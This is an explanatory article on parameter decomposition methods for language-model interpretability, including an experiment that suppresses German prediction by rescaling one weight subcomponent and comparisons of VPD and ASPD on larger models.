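Bushnaq and colleagues compared the decomposition with transcoders trained on the same model. Some were per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates a single MLP, and others were cross-layer transcoders. The team replaced all four MLPs with transcoders at once and measured how much the loss increased.

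The comparison depends on what counts as one active part. A VPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix, and each MLP has two, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. The researchers therefore counted in three ways: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP, and total parameters in the active parts. At the same level of activity, VPD increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder by all three measures.

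But VPD had an advantage in this test because it trains on the model's final output and ordinary transcoders do not. When Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the final output, VPD no longer clearly outperformed them. The results depended heavily on whether the transcoders received the activations that the original model would have produced or the activations that resulted from the earlier replacements, including their errors. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, for per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

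| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders do better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for, and far worse under the others. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on activations that contain errors learn to compensate for one another's mistakes as well as to imitate the MLPs. A VPD subcomponent has less room to compensate in this way because it is part of the original weights. This is a good argument against training transcoders on the final output, but not directly against transcoders trained in the usual way.

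The researchers also tested whether each subcomponent responds to a coherent kind of text. They gave a language model sets of examples in which all but one activated the same subcomponent or transcoder feature, and asked it to find the exception. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as standard transcoder features, and better than features trained on the final output.

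Ignoring causal importances below 0.1 drastically improved VPD's score. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this cut-off by noting that it raises the loss only slightly, from 2.94 to 2.95. But the score only measures how coherent the examples are. A subcomponent that responded to French text might score well without helping the model write French.

### Does a larger dictionary split the pieces?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are prone to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A feature for plural subjects might split into one for German and another for French, even though the model is the same. The number of language-specific features can therefore depend on the size of the dictionary.

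Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD for this by training it with half, one, two and four times the number of subcomponents in their main decomposition. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were in use, meaning active at least once per million tokens. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The main decomposition is one of the four tested, but its earlier total of 9,972 is not comparable with these counts because it uses a threshold on average causal importance.

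The ablation rule discourages such splitting. If VPD divided a mechanism into overlapping pieces, turning on the supposedly unneeded ones would make the output too large, as in the earlier example where the input is the same for German and French.

A second test compared the directions that the pieces write to. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in the larger one, which suggests that they had split. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. This is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and even VPD runs of the same size had an average best similarity of only 0.48 between write vectors. Many subcomponents may have lacked multiple matches because they had no match at all.

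The stable count is better evidence, but only about splitting caused by extra capacity. When German and French appear in separate inputs, the frequency penalty can still favour splitting a shared piece, whatever the size of the dictionary. However, Bushnaq and colleagues found a technical cause for the splitting that occurred in SPD when its importance penalty was too high. SPD allowed masks to become slightly negative, and preventing this largely removed the problem.

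### Two accounts of closing a bracket

To study a particular prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues build an attribution graph of the subcomponents involved and their estimated influence on one another. They keep the subcomponents fixed and recalculate the causal importances for that prediction alone. The graph depends greatly on how they test whether a subcomponent is needed.

One example is the prompt "< u , v", after which the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The naive way to build the graph is to remove all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once and check whether the model still makes the same prediction. This produces a graph of 14 subcomponents, which predicts ">" correctly. But the prediction fails completely when an optimiser chooses which of the omitted subcomponents to restore. If the search for the graph includes such adversarial ablations from the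 start, the resulting graph has 158 subcomponents.

The larger graph includes five subcomponents in the second layer's attention output matrix, at the position of "v". Ablating this layer's attention output subcomponents at that position in the original model reduces the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so they are clearly important. When the researchers remove them from the graph, the probability falls to 0.021 under adversarial ablation but stays at almost 1 under the naive test, which would therefore have classed an essential step as unnecessary.

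A likely reason is that the naive test also removes the parts of the model that favour other tokens. Without them, a small push towards ">" is enough. The same happens with "The princess lost her crown", where the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A naive graph of only six subcomponents raises this to 0.895. This is a warning sign, because a faithful account of the model should not outperform it. Adversarial ablation reduces the probability to below 0.0005.

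The results for a matching prompt about a prince suggest that the choice of test could distort comparisons between languages. The naive graphs for "princess" and "prince" have six subcomponents each and none in common. The graphs built with adversarial ablation have 150 subcomponents for "princess" and 160 for "prince", and 95 of those in the princess graph also appear at the same position in the prince graph. A researcher who used the naive test on a German sentence and its French translation might likewise report two separate circuits when the sentences share most of their subcomponents.

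Even the larger graphs are incomplete. In the graph for "princess", adversarial ablation still reduces the probability of "her" to 0.443. The influences between subcomponents are also estimated from gradients, and these estimates can be badly wrong when, for example, an attention head already attends almost entirely to one token. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the graphs as a record of where information flows, not as a full account of how the model computes its answer.

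### Foreign text grouped with code and LaTeX

The bracket graph also contains the most direct hint about how this model treats other languages. Two subcomponents in the third layer's attention output matrix appear active in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), mathematical writing, computer science, code and foreign-language text. A value subcomponent in the second layer has an automatically generated label that refers to fragments of proper nouns, foreign words and technical words.

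One interpretation is that the model distinguishes ordinary English prose from everything else, and puts French in the same broad category as Python. The training data makes this plausible. GitHub code and arXiv papers together make up about a fifth of the probable training text, compared with about 1% for EuroParl, so a mechanism useful for all unusual text would be shaped mainly by code and mathematics.

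Tokenization is another possible explanation. Gao and colleagues found that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced the shortest tokens in code, mathematics, scientific papers and EuroParl. The two subcomponents activate on almost the same kinds of text, so they might be responding to words broken into small fragments, whatever the language.

Either way, ablating them to suppress French could also impair the model's handling of code. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test this, and they based their descriptions of the subcomponents on examples of text in which those subcomponents are active. Three subcomponents out of nearly 10,000 are also weak evidence about whether others respond to French alone.

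### Weights that do nothing useful

A decomposition that adds up to a model's weights includes everything in those weights, some of which may serve no purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied this problem at Anthropic in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices together to calculate how strongly each token or feature directly affects every other feature and every possible next token. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", which all pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so unrelated connections overlap.

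One example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. It usually does little harm because other contributions outweigh it. Turner, Wu and Batson call such weights interference weights, meaning connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

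Interference can easily mislead someone looking for relationships between languages, because the size of a weight does not show whether a connection is meaningful. One feature in their model responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. These connections are ineffective or harmful, so they are no evidence that the model processes French and Arabic together. By contrast, the largest weights of a Chinese feature point to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, which makes sense for that feature.

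Turner, Wu and Batson therefore also measured each virtual weight's effectiveness (how much it changes the model's predictions) and helpfulness (how much it improves them). Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights increased the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1 nats. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, while those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

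They expect similar interference in APD and VPD. If a subcomponent in one layer writes in a direction that overlaps slightly with the direction a later subcomponent reads, multiplying the two gives a connection even if the model never uses it.

VPD partly addresses this problem because it measures a subcomponent's effect on the output at a particular token, not the size of its weights. A subcomponent that contributes only negligible interference at a French token should have a causal importance of 0 there, so it would not appear in that token's graph. But VPD uses the original model's predictions as its standard, so it tests for what Turner, Wu and Batson call effectiveness, not helpfulness.

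Researchers need to know effectiveness to predict the side effects of an edit, because harmful weights also affect the output. Effectiveness is a poorer guide to what the model has usefully learned about French. Interference becomes a problem again when researchers move from individual prompts to a general description of how subcomponents interact, because they then have to decide which possible connections matter.

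### Editing a single subcomponent

Bushnaq and colleagues tried one edit by hand. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond almost only to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the write vector of one of these so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, but it had some effect on other predictions.

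The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small low-rank matrix to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby tokens than the manual edit, but more on the rest of the data. When trained on 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on both. The researchers used the first editing technique they tried, and more careful ones might narrow the gap.

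They also chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons. It is not clear that the model separates any language this neatly. Some subcomponents respond to foreign text, code and LaTeX alike, which suggests that at least some of the processing of foreign text is not separate.

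## Suppressing German by rescaling one weight component

The German experiment changed how strongly a few subcomponents act without changing their read and write vectors, whereas the emoticon edit changed what one subcomponent writes. Lucius Bushnaq, the first author of the VPD paper, published the experiment on 25 June 2026. He wanted to destroy the 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German while preserving its English, and chose German because it seemed to be the model's strongest foreign language.

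He also meant the experiment to check the decomposition. As Goodfire argued when presenting the emoticon edit, if subcomponents cleanly isolate a model's mechanisms, they should allow clean, targeted changes.

### Sixteen multipliers

Each chosen subcomponent UVᵀ gets a multiplier m. In effect, the edit turns the weight matrix W into

W′ = W + (m − 1)UVᵀ

As with VPD's masks, a multiplier of 1 leaves the subcomponent unchanged and 0 removes it. Unlike a mask, the multiplier has the same value for all text and can be any number. A multiplier of 2 doubles the subcomponent's strength, and −1 keeps its strength but reverses the direction it writes in.

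Training adjusts only the multipliers, using a loss with two parts. One rewards higher cross-entropy on German, but only up to 10.83 nats, the score of a model that gives every token the same probability. The other penalises any change in the model's predictions on English text.

The German and English training text came from EuroParl, which is also in the Pile. Bushnaq varied the amount of German text from 2 to 2,048 tokens and did not limit the English. He ran every setting with nine random seeds, each with a different block of German text. To measure side effects, he used held-out EuroParl passages with the same content in German, French, Spanish and Italian, as well as general English from the Pile and computer code.

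The main LoRA baselines covered all 24 weight matrices and had about 55,000 trainable numbers at rank 1 and 221,000 at rank 4. The first version of the subcomponent edit had 16 trainable numbers, one for each top-ranked subcomponent.

Eleven of the sixteen subcomponents are in the last layer, three in the first and two in the third. According to figures from Bushnaq and colleagues, the last layer has about 35% of all subcomponents in use and 45% of those needed at an average token. Eleven in sixteen is therefore higher than expected by chance, but not dramatically.

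Thirteen of the sixteen automatically generated labels concerned foreign or non-English text in general, one mentioned German alongside Swedish and Finnish, and one mentioned German and no other language. Bushnaq elsewhere counts fourteen general labels, presumably because he includes the one that mentions Swedish and Finnish.

When German training text was scarce, the sixteen multipliers reduced German performance to chance level with less damage to English than rank-1 LoRA caused. LoRA caught up with more training text and eventually did better. With 2,048 German tokens, both methods did well on the kinds of text they had trained on, but they often damaged or ruined the model's performance in French, Spanish and Italian. LoRA also sometimes badly damaged performance on general English text from the Pile, even though it preserved performance on English text from the European Parliament.

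The damage to other languages drew attention to a mistake in Bushnaq's instructions to the AI agent that ran the experiment. He had told it to preserve English, when he should have told it to preserve everything except German, so neither method was trained to preserve French. The mistake made the experiment more informative, because someone who edits a real model can't list everything that the edit should leave alone.

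Both methods preserved code, although the training text contained none. Bushnaq suggests that the sixteen subcomponents may not treat code as a foreign language. Consistent with this, none of them is in the third layer's attention output matrix, which contains the two subcomponents that seemed to respond to foreign text, code and LaTeX. For LoRA, he guesses that the model may give some probability to code even in English passages, so the penalty on changed predictions may have protected code.

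### One multiplier

Bushnaq then dropped fifteen of the subcomponents and kept the one whose label mentioned only German, which reduced the edit to a single number. The remaining subcomponent, h.3.attn.v_proj:513, is subcomponent 513 of the value matrix in layer 3, which is the last of the four layers because the numbering starts at 0.

The table compares this edit with the LoRA baselines. The second column gives how much German training text is needed to reach chance level with less than 0.1 nats of damage to English. The third describes side effects in runs with 2,048 German tokens.

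| Edit | German tokens needed | French, Spanish and Italian | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplier, reversed | About 4 | French and Spanish almost unchanged, Italian damaged | 1 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, all matrices | 32 | Often badly damaged | About 55,000 |
| Rank-4 LoRA, all matrices | 32 | Damaged, but less than with rank 1 | About 221,000 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, same value matrix only | Fewer than the other LoRAs, more than the multiplier | Badly damaged | 1,536 |

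Four tokens can be enough because training only has to decide which way to move one number, and how far. The experiment used more German text than that, because Bushnaq chose the learning rate for every method and budget by checking results on a separate set of EuroParl passages. This included LoRA, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but someone starting from nothing would need more than four tokens.

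The limit on English damage is also fairly loose. A rise of 0.1 nats would take the model's overall loss from 2.71 to 2.81, close to the 2.84 it had reached after 27% of its training. The edit stayed below this limit, but one that only just met it would still make the model noticeably worse.

The most informative baseline is the LoRA confined to the same value matrix. Rescaling a subcomponent adds a multiple of UVᵀ to the matrix, which is a rank-one change, so the confined LoRA could have learned exactly the same edit, as could the LoRAs that covered every matrix. Instead, the confined LoRA learned other edits that suppressed German equally well but ruined French, Spanish and Italian, and caused small but noticeable damage to general English.

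The advantage therefore comes from the two directions that the decomposition supplied, not from the choice of matrix or the low rank of the change. Many rank-one changes to this matrix suppress German and preserve English, and nothing in the training text steered LoRA towards one that also preserved French. The decomposition had separated a direction for German from most of what the model uses for French and Spanish, so only the narrower edit was available.

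This is the best evidence so far that a parameter decomposition can separate one language from others in a way that affects the model's output. The separation seems only partial, however. Judging by their labels, most of the subcomponents that ranked highest for German seem to respond to foreign languages in general, and rescaling all sixteen together often damaged several languages. The model therefore seems to have some subcomponents that serve many foreign languages and at least one that is more specific to German. Because the subcomponents were ranked for German, the ranking doesn't show whether French has a subcomponent of its own.

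Italian is the exception. Bushnaq suspected that the label was wrong and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to check what the subcomponent responds to. Claude found that it was not purely German, and his own brief look at examples suggested the same. Bushnaq and colleagues had already found such errors in their automatic labels. The labels for two query subcomponents left out that they respond mainly to tokens near the start of a passage. A label based on examples in which a subcomponent is active can easily omit a less common use.

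One subcomponent could affect both languages in at least two ways. German and Italian might both have a positive dot product with the read vector, in which case the model gives them the same signal. Or one might have a positive dot product and the other a negative one, as in the merged subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs. In the second case, the decomposition would have failed to separate two pieces, and with a better one, suppressing German might not affect Italian. Measuring the sign of the dot product in each language would help distinguish these cases.

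### Reversing and amplifying

In some runs, training made the multiplier negative, so the subcomponent wrote the opposite of its usual output. In others, the multiplier became large and positive. Both solutions could bring German to around chance level, but the negative one did less damage elsewhere. The favourable results for the single multiplier come from the negative solution.

To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that the subcomponent's read vector has a dot product of 4 with the activations at a typical German token and 0.05 at a typical English one. With a multiplier of 1, the subcomponent contributes 4 units of its write vector in German and 0.05 in English. A multiplier of −3 changes the German contribution to −12, a shift of 16, and the English one to −0.15, a shift of 0.2. A multiplier of 5 produces shifts of the same size in the opposite direction.

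If the write vector makes German words more likely, reversing it makes them less likely, so the loss on German rises quickly. Amplifying it at first only strengthens a correct signal, and the loss rises sharply only once that signal is strong enough to obscure the information about which German word should come next. If this took a multiplier of 20, the contribution in English would shift by 0.95 instead of 0.2. Bushnaq similarly explains that suppressing German where it occurs should have fewer side effects than amplifying it until the model breaks.

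He does not explain why some runs reached the worse solution of amplifying the component, but the model's original training is a likely reason. It had already adjusted the weights to predict text well, including German, so small changes to the multiplier in either direction should make little difference at first. The few German tokens in a particular run may then determine which way the multiplier starts to move. If so, anyone repeating the experiment could avoid the amplifying solution by capping the multiplier at 1.

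VPD does not guarantee that reversing a subcomponent will preserve the model's English, because its training does not test negative or large positive multipliers. The small damage to English is therefore a separate finding about this subcomponent, and others might behave differently.

### Control and storage

The edit could suppress German by destroying the model's knowledge of the language or by preventing the model from using that knowledge. Bushnaq does not discuss which happened, but his results favour the second explanation.

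One reason is that even a model with no ability in German should do better than chance. A model that had learned only which tokens are common in German would have a loss below the chance level of 10.83 nats. For example, if German text used only 10,000 of the 50,277 tokens, spreading the probability evenly over those would give a loss of 9.21 nats. Some tokens are far more common than others, so matching their frequencies would lower the loss further.

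The edited model should also be able to predict some tokens in a German passage without knowing any German, because its English is largely intact and both languages use commas, full stops and numbers. If such tokens make up 10% of the text and have an average loss of 2.5 nats, the other 90% must average about 11.76 nats for the overall loss to be 10.83. The model would then predict German words worse than if it guessed evenly among all tokens.

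A model that lacks the machinery for a language may fall back on common words. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the same 67-million-parameter model with only the subcomponents it needs for CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. On English text, this reduced model tended to predict a single token, "the". Its predictions were poor in the way one would expect if it used only word frequencies.

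The loss alone does not settle the question. A model that had never seen German might confidently predict English words in a German passage, and it too could score at chance level or worse. The edited model may be doing something similar, so an average loss of 10.83 does not mean that it gives all tokens the same probability. The results are probably close to 10.83 because the training objective stopped rewarding further damage at that level.

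The multiplier provides stronger evidence. Setting it to 0 removes the subcomponent's contribution, including any information it holds. If that were enough to reduce German prediction to chance, training would not have needed to make the multiplier negative. In the reversing runs, German prediction reached chance only after the sign changed. The model must therefore still predict German better than chance without the subcomponent, using weights that the edit leaves unchanged.

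The subcomponent is also too simple to store a language, because it reads only one number from the activations at each token. That number could indicate that a passage is in German, or how strongly it resembles German, but not which of thousands of German words should come next or whether a noun is masculine or feminine.

Because the subcomponent is in a value matrix, it may mark earlier tokens as German, and attention could carry this mark to the position where the model predicts the next token. The last MLP and the output vocabulary would then use the mark to favour German words. Reversing the mark would make the same weights work against German. This account fits the results, but Bushnaq did not trace the steps after the value matrix.

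The experiment therefore identifies a place where a small change has a large effect on whether the model predicts German, but not where the model stores German vocabulary or grammar. Setting the multiplier back to 1 restores the original model. Someone who wanted to remove German permanently would have to change other weights as well.

The distinction between hiding knowledge and removing it has also come up in other attempts to make models forget. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined open-weight models after various methods had supposedly removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. The study compared individual neurons before and after the change and did not involve languages, so it shows only that poor performance after an edit is weak evidence that the knowledge is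 gone.

Two measurements would test the control-point interpretation directly. The simpler is the loss on German at every multiplier, especially at 0, which would show how well the model can still handle German without the subcomponent. The other is how quickly German returns when the remaining weights are briefly retrained on it, with the multiplier held at its negative value. If German returned much faster than a model could learn it from scratch, the model must still have contained the knowledge.

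Neither measurement would show whether the edited model still understands German. The experiment measured only how well the model predicts German tokens that follow other German tokens. Understanding could be tested by placing an English translation after its German original and, separately, after an unrelated German passage. If the edited model predicted the English better after the matching original, it would still be extracting information from German. With a model this small, the improvement might come mostly from names and numbers.

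### How far the result reaches

The comparison with LoRA depends on whether one counts the German text already used for the decomposition and the labels. Bushnaq says that using a single multiplier is cheating in a sense because of this earlier use. If German makes up about 0.05% of the training text, one batch of the decomposition's training, with 64 passages of 512 tokens each, contains about 16 German tokens on average, four times as many as the edit needed.

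The result is still not trivial, because giving LoRA 2,048 German tokens did not stop it from damaging French and Spanish. But a fairer competitor would also start with a direction associated with German. A researcher could take the average difference between German and English activations at the value matrix, treat it as a "German direction", and train one number that sets how much of it the matrix passes on. This edit would also be rank one. If it left French and Spanish intact too, the decomposition would have added little to a much simpler calculation.

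The experiment also lacks a comparison with sparse autoencoders. Their features describe activations, so they can't directly replace weight components. The closest equivalent would be to subtract a German feature from the activations wherever it is active and measure the damage to the same languages. This baseline is worth taking seriously because a single feature controlled French output in Gemma 3. Without this comparison, the German result does not show that parameter decomposition separates languages better than other methods.

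Bushnaq also did not report what happens when the same procedure rescales a different subcomponent. Cao and colleagues included such a control when they edited weights using their own decomposition. They measured how much of an edit's effect fell on the features it was meant to change and divided this by the result for a random edit, so a ratio of 1 meant the edit was no better targeted than a random one. They needed the comparison because larger weight pieces produce stronger edits, which makes raw scores misleading. For German, the obvious controls are rescaling each of the other fifteen subcomponents separately and rescaling random subcomponents of similar size in the same value matrix.

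Bushnaq chose the single subcomponent after seeing that the sixteen damaged other languages, and he then evaluated it on those same languages. The selection rule was simple and only one label met it, which limits the risk of a lucky choice. Still, fixing a rule in advance and applying it to a new language would give better evidence. Another option is to train every multiplier with a penalty for departing from 1, so that training selects a few subcomponents. Bushnaq's preliminary attempt at this seemed to work, but he did not follow it up.

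Running the experiment as intended, with a training penalty that covers French and Spanish as well as English, would also be useful. LoRA would probably learn not to damage French and Spanish, and much of the multiplier's advantage might disappear. The fair test would then be on languages not used in either edit, such as Dutch or Swedish. Dutch would be particularly interesting because it is closely related to German, so damage to it could show whether the subcomponent tracks a single language or a family.

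German is only one target, and possibly an easy one. Repeating the edit for French, Spanish and Italian would show how often rescaling one subcomponent is enough to suppress a language. It would also show whether suppressing Italian damages German, as suppressing German damaged Italian. If the best edit for Italian used the same subcomponent and damaged German, that subcomponent would control both languages. If it used a different one and spared German, the earlier damage to Italian would look more like an accident of this decomposition.

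All the text in the four European languages came from parliamentary proceedings. According to *The Pile*, multilingual sources were chosen mainly on whether their English part was worth including by itself, so the model's exposure to German was largely a by-product. Parliamentary German may make up much of the German in its training data. The passages were held out from the edit, but the model may have seen some of them in its original training. The edit spared English from the same parliament, so it did not simply suppress parliamentary language. Testing whether it suppresses German in general would require German from other sources, such as news or fiction.

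The result also comes from one decomposition of one model. A researcher could look for a German subcomponent in each of the five runs that Bushnaq and colleagues compared, and repeat the edit on any they find. If most runs contained one, and editing it had similar side effects, the subcomponent would probably reflect the model's own structure. If only one run did, Bushnaq's result may have been due to chance in his decomposition.

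Decomposing only the parts of the model that handle German could reduce the computation needed for such repetitions. Vigouroux and Sharkey did this for CSS with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. They found 1,638 subcomponents. Many were also active in other kinds of text, so they could not remove CSS by deleting all of them, and they looked for subcomponents that were often active in CSS and rarely elsewhere. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents made the model worse at CSS and left its handling of other languages unchanged.

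The CSS result, which did not require reversing anything, supports the idea that this model has parts specific to one kind of text. A German version of the experiment would need French, Italian and English in the comparison text, and it could still miss redundant German mechanisms.

Other researchers could run most of these tests now because the decomposition code is public. Bushnaq's fine-tuning code is not public, but he describes that part as very basic.

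## Parameter decomposition in larger models

The German experiment used a model that predicts German poorly, so it can reveal little about how a fluent model handles German. Studying a fluent model would require decomposing a much larger one. The largest model with a published complete decomposition by VPD is still the 67-million-parameter model from Bushnaq and colleagues, although they wrote in May 2026 that their approach was more or less ready for models that people care about. Two other groups ran VPD on parts of larger models and got poor results.

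### Two sentences and two lines of code

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, an early attempt, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD, VPD's predecessor, to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. They used only two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf, and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the direction of one subcomponent, which was active only on "Woods", made the model much less likely to predict "golf". For basketball, they had to suppress one direction at Bryant's first name and another at his surname. The golf edit did not remove the reverse association, since the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

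Training a decomposition on only two sentences leaves it underdetermined, just as training on only German text would. Vigouroux and Sharkey demonstrated this problem in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its token tables. They targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". When they trained the decomposition on these lines alone, ablating any of the subcomponents strongly affected the model's behaviour on other text.

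They then added general text to the training and gave each matrix a catch-all piece for everything the two lines don't use. This produced 248 subcomponents, some of them specific to one line. Removing those erased that line's completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. Swapping write vectors within two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The method keeps VPD's adversarial ablations, so this strict test can work in a model with three times as many decomposed weights, although two memorised phrases are a much easier target than a language.

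### One code for features and weights

ASPD, which Cao and colleagues published in September 2026, scales to models with billions of parameters by changing the goal of the decomposition. An encoder reads the residual stream at each token and produces a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. A decoder rebuilds the residual stream from these numbers, as in a sparse autoencoder, so entry 500 might represent the feature "German plural noun". Each number also switches one piece of a weight matrix on or off, so this feature would describe when piece 500 acts.

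With v and u for a piece's read and write vectors and x for the matrix's input, the reconstructed output is

ŷ = g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

where each gate g is 0 or 1. On average, 32 gates are open at a token. The local reconstruction loss is the squared distance between ŷ and the matrix's true output. For example, the earlier matrix with rows (3, 6) and (2, 2) turns (1, 1) into (9, 4). With only its first piece open, the output is (9, 3), and the loss is 1. A separate loss penalises errors in rebuilding the residual stream.

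VPD learns mainly from changes in the model's final predictions, so its training signal has to pass back through every later layer, whereas ASPD's signal comes directly from the matrix it decomposes. The disadvantage of ASPD's local loss is that it counts every error in the matrix's output, including errors that would not affect what later layers compute.

To connect pieces in successive matrices, Cao and colleagues estimate how strongly piece 1 feeds piece 2:

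interaction = average of [g₂ × g₁(v₁·x)] × (u₁·v₂)

The average is over tokens. Suppose piece 1 contributes 2 units of its write vector at one token in ten and nothing elsewhere, and piece 2 is on at all of those tokens. The average is then 0.2, and if u₁ and v₂ have a dot product of 0.5, the interaction is 0.1. If one piece is on only in German and another only in French, their interaction is 0, however well their vectors match.

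Contributions can also cancel out when averaged across languages. If piece 1 contributed 2 units to piece 2 in German and −2 equally often in French, its average contribution would be 0, even though it affects piece 2 in both languages. A multilingual study should therefore calculate the score separately for each language.

Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 pieces and used these scores to choose which connections to study closely. They traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Deleting one query piece and one key piece strongly suppressed an attention head's focus on the repeated "John". But they found no piece specific to "Mary", and they could not explain the differences between several pieces for "token after a name".

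In this decomposition, the query, key and value matrices of each layer share one set of gates, so pieces with the same number in these three matrices are active on the same tokens. If three such pieces all seemed specific to German, that would count as only one finding.

### Tests on Gemma and Qwen

For their main comparison, Cao and colleagues decomposed an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. They trained every method on 2 billion tokens and aimed for an average of 32 active pieces per token.

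They measured readability with an odd-one-out test like the one Bushnaq and colleagues used, which gives the intruder score in the table. To test edits, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and picked one of its features as the target. They then deleted the pieces estimated to affect that feature most. The edit ratio is the target's share of the total change in feature activations, relative to a random edit.

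| Method | Intruder score: GPT-2 / Gemma / Qwen | Edit ratio: GPT-2 / Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 / 0.62 / 0.57 | 3.1 / 2.7 / 6.7 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.54 / 0.29 / 0.60 | 3.0 / 4.3 / 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 / 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.9 / 0.5 / 0.9 |
| VPD with the local loss added | 0.43 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.3 / 0.7 / 1.1 |
| Chance or random edit | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were about as hard to interpret as random sets of examples, and edits made with them were no better targeted than random edits. The pieces also overlapped heavily on Gemma, where the sets of tokens that activated two different pieces had an average overlap of 0.44 (1 means identical), compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

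The edit ratios make the edits look more localised than they are. On Qwen, only 5.3% of the change from an ASPD edit fell on the target feature, compared with 5.0% for the transcoder and 2.0% for VPD. ASPD's ratio is much higher than the transcoder's mainly because random edits with ASPD's pieces were less localised.

The test also measured changes only at tokens where the target feature was active. An edit aimed at a feature for German plurals could therefore damage the model's predictions on all French text without affecting the edit's score. The German experiment was a harder test in this respect because it measured the loss on several other languages.

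### Was it a fair test of VPD?

These results are good evidence that VPD does not work on large models when used this way, but weaker evidence that it can't work on them at all. Bushnaq and colleagues designed VPD to decompose all of a model's matrices together. When it decomposes a single matrix, the rest of the model still works normally, and the final predictions may depend little on which pieces of that matrix are missing. VPD would then have little to learn from. The loss weights also differed from those in the original work, and a method's inventors are usually better at tuning it.

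Cao and colleagues tried to improve VPD's results. Ignoring causal importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done, raised its intruder score on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53, about level with the transcoder. On Gemma and Qwen, the scores rose only to 0.22 and 0.26. Adjusting the sparsity penalty during training to keep about 32 pieces active did not help. Combining the local loss with the cut-off at 0.1 gave 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen, so a weak training signal was probably part of the problem.

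Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They ran VPD on one MLP matrix of GPT-2 small for up to 1.6 billion tokens, but it never reproduced the model's predictions closely enough for their comparison. A version trained to match the matrix's output did. They too decomposed a single matrix, so their result does not rule out VPD doing better on a whole model.

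### What ASPD gives up

ASPD drops VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the original matrix and that inactive pieces be removable in any combination. This makes training easier, but it can produce misleading answers about languages.

The earlier matrix reads (1, 0, 0), where the first number stands for plural, and writes u for both German and French plurals. ASPD could learn separate features for German and French plurals and give each its own piece that reads (1, 0, 0) and writes u. Only one piece would be on at a time, so the reconstruction would be perfect. A researcher would see two language-specific mechanisms, even though the model uses a single mechanism for both languages.

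Each piece equals the whole original matrix, so the two add up to twice the original. An edit that subtracted the "German" piece from the real weights would leave nothing, which would destroy the model's handling of French plurals as well. VPD would reject this decomposition because turning on both pieces gives 2u instead of u.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation requirement prevents feature splitting by design and could make weight edits more reliable, but they leave it out for practical reasons. Adding a random-ablation version of it to the transcoder lowered the transcoder's intruder score on Qwen from 0.60 to 0.22. But removing the ablation losses from VPD with the local loss lowered its edit ratio on Qwen from 1.1 to 0.4. The requirement may therefore help with edits even when it makes the pieces harder to interpret, although both edit ratios are poor.

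ASPD's looser requirements also make a transcoder a special case of it. In ASPD, the encoder determines whether a piece is on, and a separate read vector determines how much it contributes. A transcoder uses one vector for both. If ASPD's encoder and read vector are identical and receive the same input, and training drops the loss for rebuilding activations, the result is a transcoder for a single matrix, without bias terms. A standard transcoder instead imitates a whole MLP, including the nonlinearity between its two matrices, so its features are not pieces of either matrix.

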